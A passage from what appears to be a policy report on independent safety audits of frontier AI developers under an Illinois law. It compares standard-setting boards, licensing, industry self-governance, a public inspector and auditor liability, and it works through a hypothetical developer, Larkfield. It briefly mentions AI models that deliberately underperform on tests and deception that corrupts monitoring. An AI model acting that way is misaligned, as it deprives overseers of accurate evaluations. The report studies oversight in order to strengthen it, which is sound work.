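| Control over publication | Not met: Anthropic had a veto | Partly met: OpenAI could redact but METR could flag redactions |
| Opinion on compliance | Not attempted | Not attempted |

METR didn't claim to meet these requirements, so the gaps aren't failures on its part, but they mean a developer couldn't use either document as an Illinois audit. A developer also couldn't use METR's November review of Anthropic's research threshold that way, since it covered only one section of the company's risk report.

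### From these cases to Illinois

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these cases compared harm under different arrangements. The EU introduced its audits for all the largest platforms at once, leaving no similar unaudited group. The rise in positive conclusions from 72 to 79 percent is some evidence that compliance improved, but not that people are safer online.

Audits in Illinois may well follow the same pattern, with many missing approvals and late documents in the first year and fewer in the second. That improvement would be valuable, since Larkfield's early use of Model D was exactly this kind of failure, but people could easily mistake the improvement for a fall in catastrophic risk.

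Null compliance should be less of a problem in Illinois than in New York. The Act's thresholds and disclosure statements make it fairly clear which companies it covers, so people would notice if one of them published no audit. However, a developer could still have discretion within the framework if it decides for itself which models are important enough to test.

European auditors had a recognised standard and a legal right to information, but on systemic risk they mostly checked whether a process existed. METR had no such right, but it was able to examine whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound because its staff understood the tests and its task wasn't limited to compliance. An Illinois auditor with similar experts on her team could demand information and also examine the reasoning. METR couldn't tell how much Anthropic had pressured the five employees who changed their survey answers, because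 it didn't have a detailed description of the follow-up. If Anthropic based a public statement about catastrophic risk on such a survey in 2028, an Illinois auditor could demand the follow-up messages.

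## Who should write the standards and check the auditors?

Suppose Larkfield's auditor had taken the head of infrastructure's word that staff could access models only through the chat tool. She would have compared six approval forms with six sets of test results, found them in order and given a clean opinion. She would also have stated in her report that she followed the Yellow Book. No outsider could have told it apart from a report based on proper work.

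### What stands behind an accounting standard

Accountants use several layers of checking, in addition to written standards, to prevent careless audits. Most of these layers would only partly cover an audit of an AI developer.

| Layer | What it might do about the careless audit | Does it cover safety audits of AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting board | Write the rule that asking people questions can't by itself show that a control works | Partly: boards exist for auditing in general, but none has authority over model evaluations |
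| Quality management inside the firm | Have a partner from outside the team read the file and ask for the server logs | Only if the auditor adopts a standard that requires it, such as the Yellow Book |
| Peer review | Have another audit organisation examine a selection of the firm's past work | Only if the auditor adopts a standard that requires it |
| Public inspection | Have a regulator reread the working papers | No: the PCAOB oversees auditors of listed companies' accounts |
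| Discipline | Suspend the auditor or take away her licence | Only for licensed accountants |
| Liability | Let people who relied on the report sue | Unclear |

An accounting firm would already have several of these layers, while a research organisation that chose a looser standard than the Yellow Book might have none.

Peer review would probably be weaker among AI evaluators than among accountants. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the developers' staff. People with such close ties may have the same blind spots. And if only six organisations did this work, each reviewer would know that the organisation it criticised might soon review it.

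There is better evidence for public inspection, though not from AI. New York auditors rechecked the city's work on hiring software and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. In Gujarat, a package of changes that included repeat measurements made pollution auditors far more truthful.

The PCAOB is the usual model for an inspector. It is a nonprofit, and the SEC approves its budget and fees. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies and broker-dealers must fund it, and it can take legal action against those that don't pay. A company that dislikes an inspection therefore can't cut off the PCAOB's funding.

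Kalkar and colleagues want a similar body to oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would examine some assessments at random, along with those with the highest stakes and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept the work, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An IVO that couldn't support its conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new work while the body reviewed its licence. Two of the four authors belong to both the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and the company Humane Intelligence, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth, but the rules they propose would also constrain evaluators.

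With eight developers, an inspector could review every audit. Random selection works well when there are thousands of audits, but inspecting two of eight each year would give a careless auditor a 25 percent chance of discovery each year, and about 58 percent over three years.

An inspector reviewing the careless Larkfield audit would quickly notice that the working papers contained no server logs. She would find it much harder to decide whether an auditor was right to accept a biology test, because no agreed method exists. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't, and phase in requirements as methods improve. Until then, an IVO would have to disclose when it had no reliable method for answering a question, and the inspector could check whether it had done so.

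### Rules that evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition of research organisations that some people expect to supply Illinois auditors, has published AEF-1, a standard on "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. Its named authors include people from METR, Transluce and AVERI, so the evaluators have largely written their own rules.

AEF-1's independence rules bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. This would help in Illinois, where the ban on financial interests may not cover an auditor's employees. But rules about personal shareholdings can't address an audit firm's business alliances, such as a deal to resell a developer's products.

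Citing AEF-1, Kalkar and colleagues report that developers commonly withhold information about their models and demand results too quickly. An evaluator could use a shared standard to resist both, because a developer that refused its terms would know that other coalition members were likely to ask for the same ones. But the Forum can't compel a developer to accept those terms.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The signatories urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as its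 own safety staff. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced two months later involved four groups but gave them much less access and editorial control than the signatories had called for.

Public bodies are also drafting rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July. The European Commission's AI Office has been consulting experts on how independent and qualified external evaluators must be. An American auditor could borrow from both, but neither body can discipline her for poor work.

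### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company tells her, while at the highest she looks for evidence that it is deceiving her.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What she might conclude | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
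| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, sometimes a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | She found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | She reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside her samples; deliberate concealment |
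| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of every model; continuous monitoring; any process or decision she wants to examine | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; computing hardware; sites she can inspect at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

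The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it is the highest level evaluators had reached by January 2026 and still gives readers more information than a company's own assessment. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, whose mistakes could do the most damage. These might, for example, be companies that had built a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year.

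At AAL-2, the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathered herself. She also checks that customers are using the same model she tested. Brundage and colleagues thought this level would be feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they called both dates uncertain.

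Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. A developer covered by the Illinois Act has more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million audit would cost it less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

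The levels don't match the accountants' terms exactly. An accountant can give limited assurance on almost any subject, but an AAL-1 audit covers one system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The paper acknowledges that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

In Illinois, AAL-1 would rarely be enough, because a few weeks of testing one model can't show whether the developer substantially complied with the law. At Larkfield, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have seen the signed approval for Model D and not investigated further. An AAL-2 auditor would have had a good chance of finding the early use if her samples included the server logs for Model D.

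### Why some prefer a standing board

A detailed standard can quickly become obsolete. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing AI audit standards one at a time can do harm, because auditors end up with many inconsistent documents that developers ignore. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards and audit methods.

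Their argument rests on several ways in which a fixed test can fail:

- The product changes. Within a year, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT, let users submit images and added an image generator. A standard written for the original text chatbot would have missed much of what people could do with the later versions.
- Larger models may gain abilities that nobody predicted, so the test may not look for them.
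- Outsiders can build new systems around an old model. In early 2023, programmers created AutoGPT, which used copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not anticipated this.
- Other technology improves. A model that can write programs may pose little biological risk until someone releases better software for designing organisms.

Manheim and colleagues want the board to cover how the company trains its models and whether employees take safety seriously, as well as the finished model. They point to aviation, where assessors ask staff how important safety is in their work. An AI auditor could similarly survey engineers anonymously about whether they would delay a release over a missing test. The answers would be weak evidence of compliance but might help the auditor decide where to look.

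The paper is persuasive about tests but less so about the rest of an audit. An auditor's duty to avoid owning the client's shares doesn't change when the client releases a new model. Long-established rules on independence, evidence and records could therefore stay the same while a board updated the technical methods.

Frequent revisions would also make it hard for developers to know in advance what the auditor will expect. GAO handles this by giving each edition of the Yellow Book an effective date. An AI board could do the same and allow emergency changes when evaluators discover a serious flaw, such as a biology test whose answers have leaked. The board would still need protection from the industry. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn of this danger, citing companies' influence over drug regulation.

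### Should accountants be in charge?

Accountants have an advantage because their profession already has licences, ethical codes, experience with confidential records and a large workforce. ACCA, one of many accountancy bodies, has more than 252,500 members in 180 countries. If the AICPA published guidance on safety audits in 2027, firms could use it to train their staff before the first Illinois audits.

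But accountants would be governing work they mostly don't understand. They could write a poor rule on how to get a model's best performance in a biology test, even if their rule on how many server logs to sample was excellent. They would also have a commercial reason to reserve the work for licensed firms, which would exclude many of the people who understand the tests.

The accounting profession could share control of an AI safety standard by having evaluators write the technical parts. This would go further than the IAASB did when it opened its sustainability standard, ISSA 5000, to specialists from outside accountancy. Sharing control would work only if the evaluators had real votes, since accountants could easily overrule a panel of advisers.

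### Can the industry govern itself?

AI developers know their own systems best, and they can act without waiting for a law. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has described how its members have outsiders check a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures meant to contain them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators. The same month, leading developers and the Trump administration endorsed a voluntary accord on self-regulation.

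A developer can interpret its own pledge narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments are to be used "where appropriate", and its members decide when that is. In October, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues criticise as vague. Under an agreement like that, the developer and the evaluator could disagree over access to almost any document.

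Kalkar and colleagues also worry that developers will decide which dangers count. They cite a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this ignores more common harms, such as those that arise when a company uses AI to screen job applicants. But the Illinois legislators set almost the same threshold, so the industry isn't solely to blame for narrow audits.

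Supporters of an industry scheme could reply that companies can pay for research without controlling it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees oversee and review its research. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would start with money from its founding members.

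A voluntary fund would be better than letting each developer pay its own evaluator, but it would last only as long as the companies wanted it to. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The trust protects the board members' contracts, but the board still needs Meta to add money. An evaluators' fund would have the same weakness, which would matter most after a damaging report.

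### Would licensing work better?

Under a licensing system, the government approves several IVOs and lets them develop their own methods, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty. An IVO that invents a better way to detect a model that deliberately does badly on tests can use it at once, without asking a committee to rewrite the rules.

American states are trying weaker versions first. In May 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state choose up to five IVOs for companies to use voluntarily. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Virginia's April law, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, only orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

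Competition could also push IVOs toward leniency, as it did with the credit-rating agencies. Another difficulty is that the government must be able to recognise a good method before it can license one. If an applicant proposes a new biology test and promises it works, an official without a laboratory has little to judge it by except the applicant's reputation.

Kalkar and colleagues have a partial answer to each problem. An independent fund would assign IVOs to developers. A developer could object to an IVO over a conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't choose the replacement. The licensing body would start by checking what it already can, such as expertise and written procedures. It would license each IVO only for particular kinds of work, so one that was good at testing classroom tutors couldn't automatically test a model's hacking skills. Inspectors could also hide test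 cases with known answers in an IVO's ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. A licence would then depend partly on how often the IVO was right.

### A public inspector

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Its appeal is that someone with no stake in the developer's approval would reread the evidence. The other three arrangements could all include such a review, but none guarantees it.

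Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, used to run OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI endorsed the bill that became the Illinois Act. AVERI would probably gain influence if audits became common, but an inspector with power over auditors could also find fault with its work.

The main practical objection to a public inspector is that it might be slow and unable to hire good people. A model evaluator could earn far more at a developer than in government. Politicians might also cut the inspector's budget or pressure it to go easy on a favoured company. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the inspector outside the civil service and funding it with compulsory fees. That would help with salaries and yearly budgets, though a legislature could still abolish it.

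Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when the law requires an assessment, companies tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued in the same article that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing only for show. Both effects are plausible, because a legal duty makes reluctant developers do something but may also make willing ones more guarded. An inspector could reduce this guardedness by letting companies discuss minor weaknesses with their auditors without publishing each one.

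The public inspector is the most convincing of the four, because it deals directly with the careless Larkfield audit. It would also work alongside the others. Accountants could supply the rules on conduct, a board of evaluators could update the technical methods, and the inspector could check the work of everyone who used them.

Illinois would need new legislation to set one up. The law would have to give the inspector a legal right to read the unredacted report and to enter the developer's secure room to read the auditor's working papers.

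### Can anyone sue a careless auditor?

The Illinois Act does not penalise careless auditors or let private individuals sue under it. Someone injured by a model would therefore probably have to sue the auditor for negligence and persuade a court that the auditor owed her a duty of care. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain that an audit was too favourable. Apart from lawsuits, an unlicensed evaluator would risk only her reputation, whereas an accountant might also lose her licence.

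In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Under that rule, an IVO could not be sued for forgetting to check which version of a model it had tested, however much harm followed. Kalkar and colleagues don't list this immunity among the provisions of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July.

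Some protection from liability may be justified. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an audit, the model later causes $1 billion in damage, and a court holds the evaluator responsible for a tenth of it. The evaluator would owe $100 million, a hundred times its fee. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, which an insurer might cover. Without insurance, a single case would bankrupt almost any small evaluator, so many would refuse the work.

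For the same reason, lawsuits alone wouldn't make small evaluators careful. An organisation with $2 million in the bank can't pay more than that, so a possible $100 million judgment deters it no more than a $2 million one. The threat of losing its accreditation after an inspection could deter it more, because that might happen even if the model never hurt anyone.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise: auditors who act in good faith would get legal protection only if they follow established best practices. This would reward careful work, but it depends on agreed practices, so it could start with the rules on records and independence and add model tests later. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude.

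The audit contract can address some narrower risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agreements between evaluators and developers include legal protection as well as terms on access, security and independence. For example, a developer could promise not to sue an evaluator for breaking into a system during an authorised test, but it couldn't waive the rights of a customer whose data the test exposed.

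### Does a good audit protect the developer?

Developers would have a strong reason to seek audits if a favourable report helped them in court. An early version of California's SB 813 offered them some protection of this kind, but Kalkar and colleagues, in their survey of American laws, list no such benefit under the version that California enacted. They list one in Connecticut, where companies verified by an approved IVO can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The phrase suggests that verification would count in the company's favour without deciding the case.

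Treating a favourable audit report as evidence is safer than letting it give the developer immunity, because the other side can still show that the auditor was careless or never examined the cause of the harm. If the report blocked every lawsuit, developers would look for the most lenient auditor, and victims would bear the losses from her mistakes.

Courts would have to read the scope of each report closely. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the IVO assessed. Larkfield's audit covered two promises about internal use in 2028. If someone later used Model F to make a biological weapon, the report could help Larkfield show that it had tested and approved the model before other staff used it, but would not show that Larkfield's safeguards for the public were good enough.
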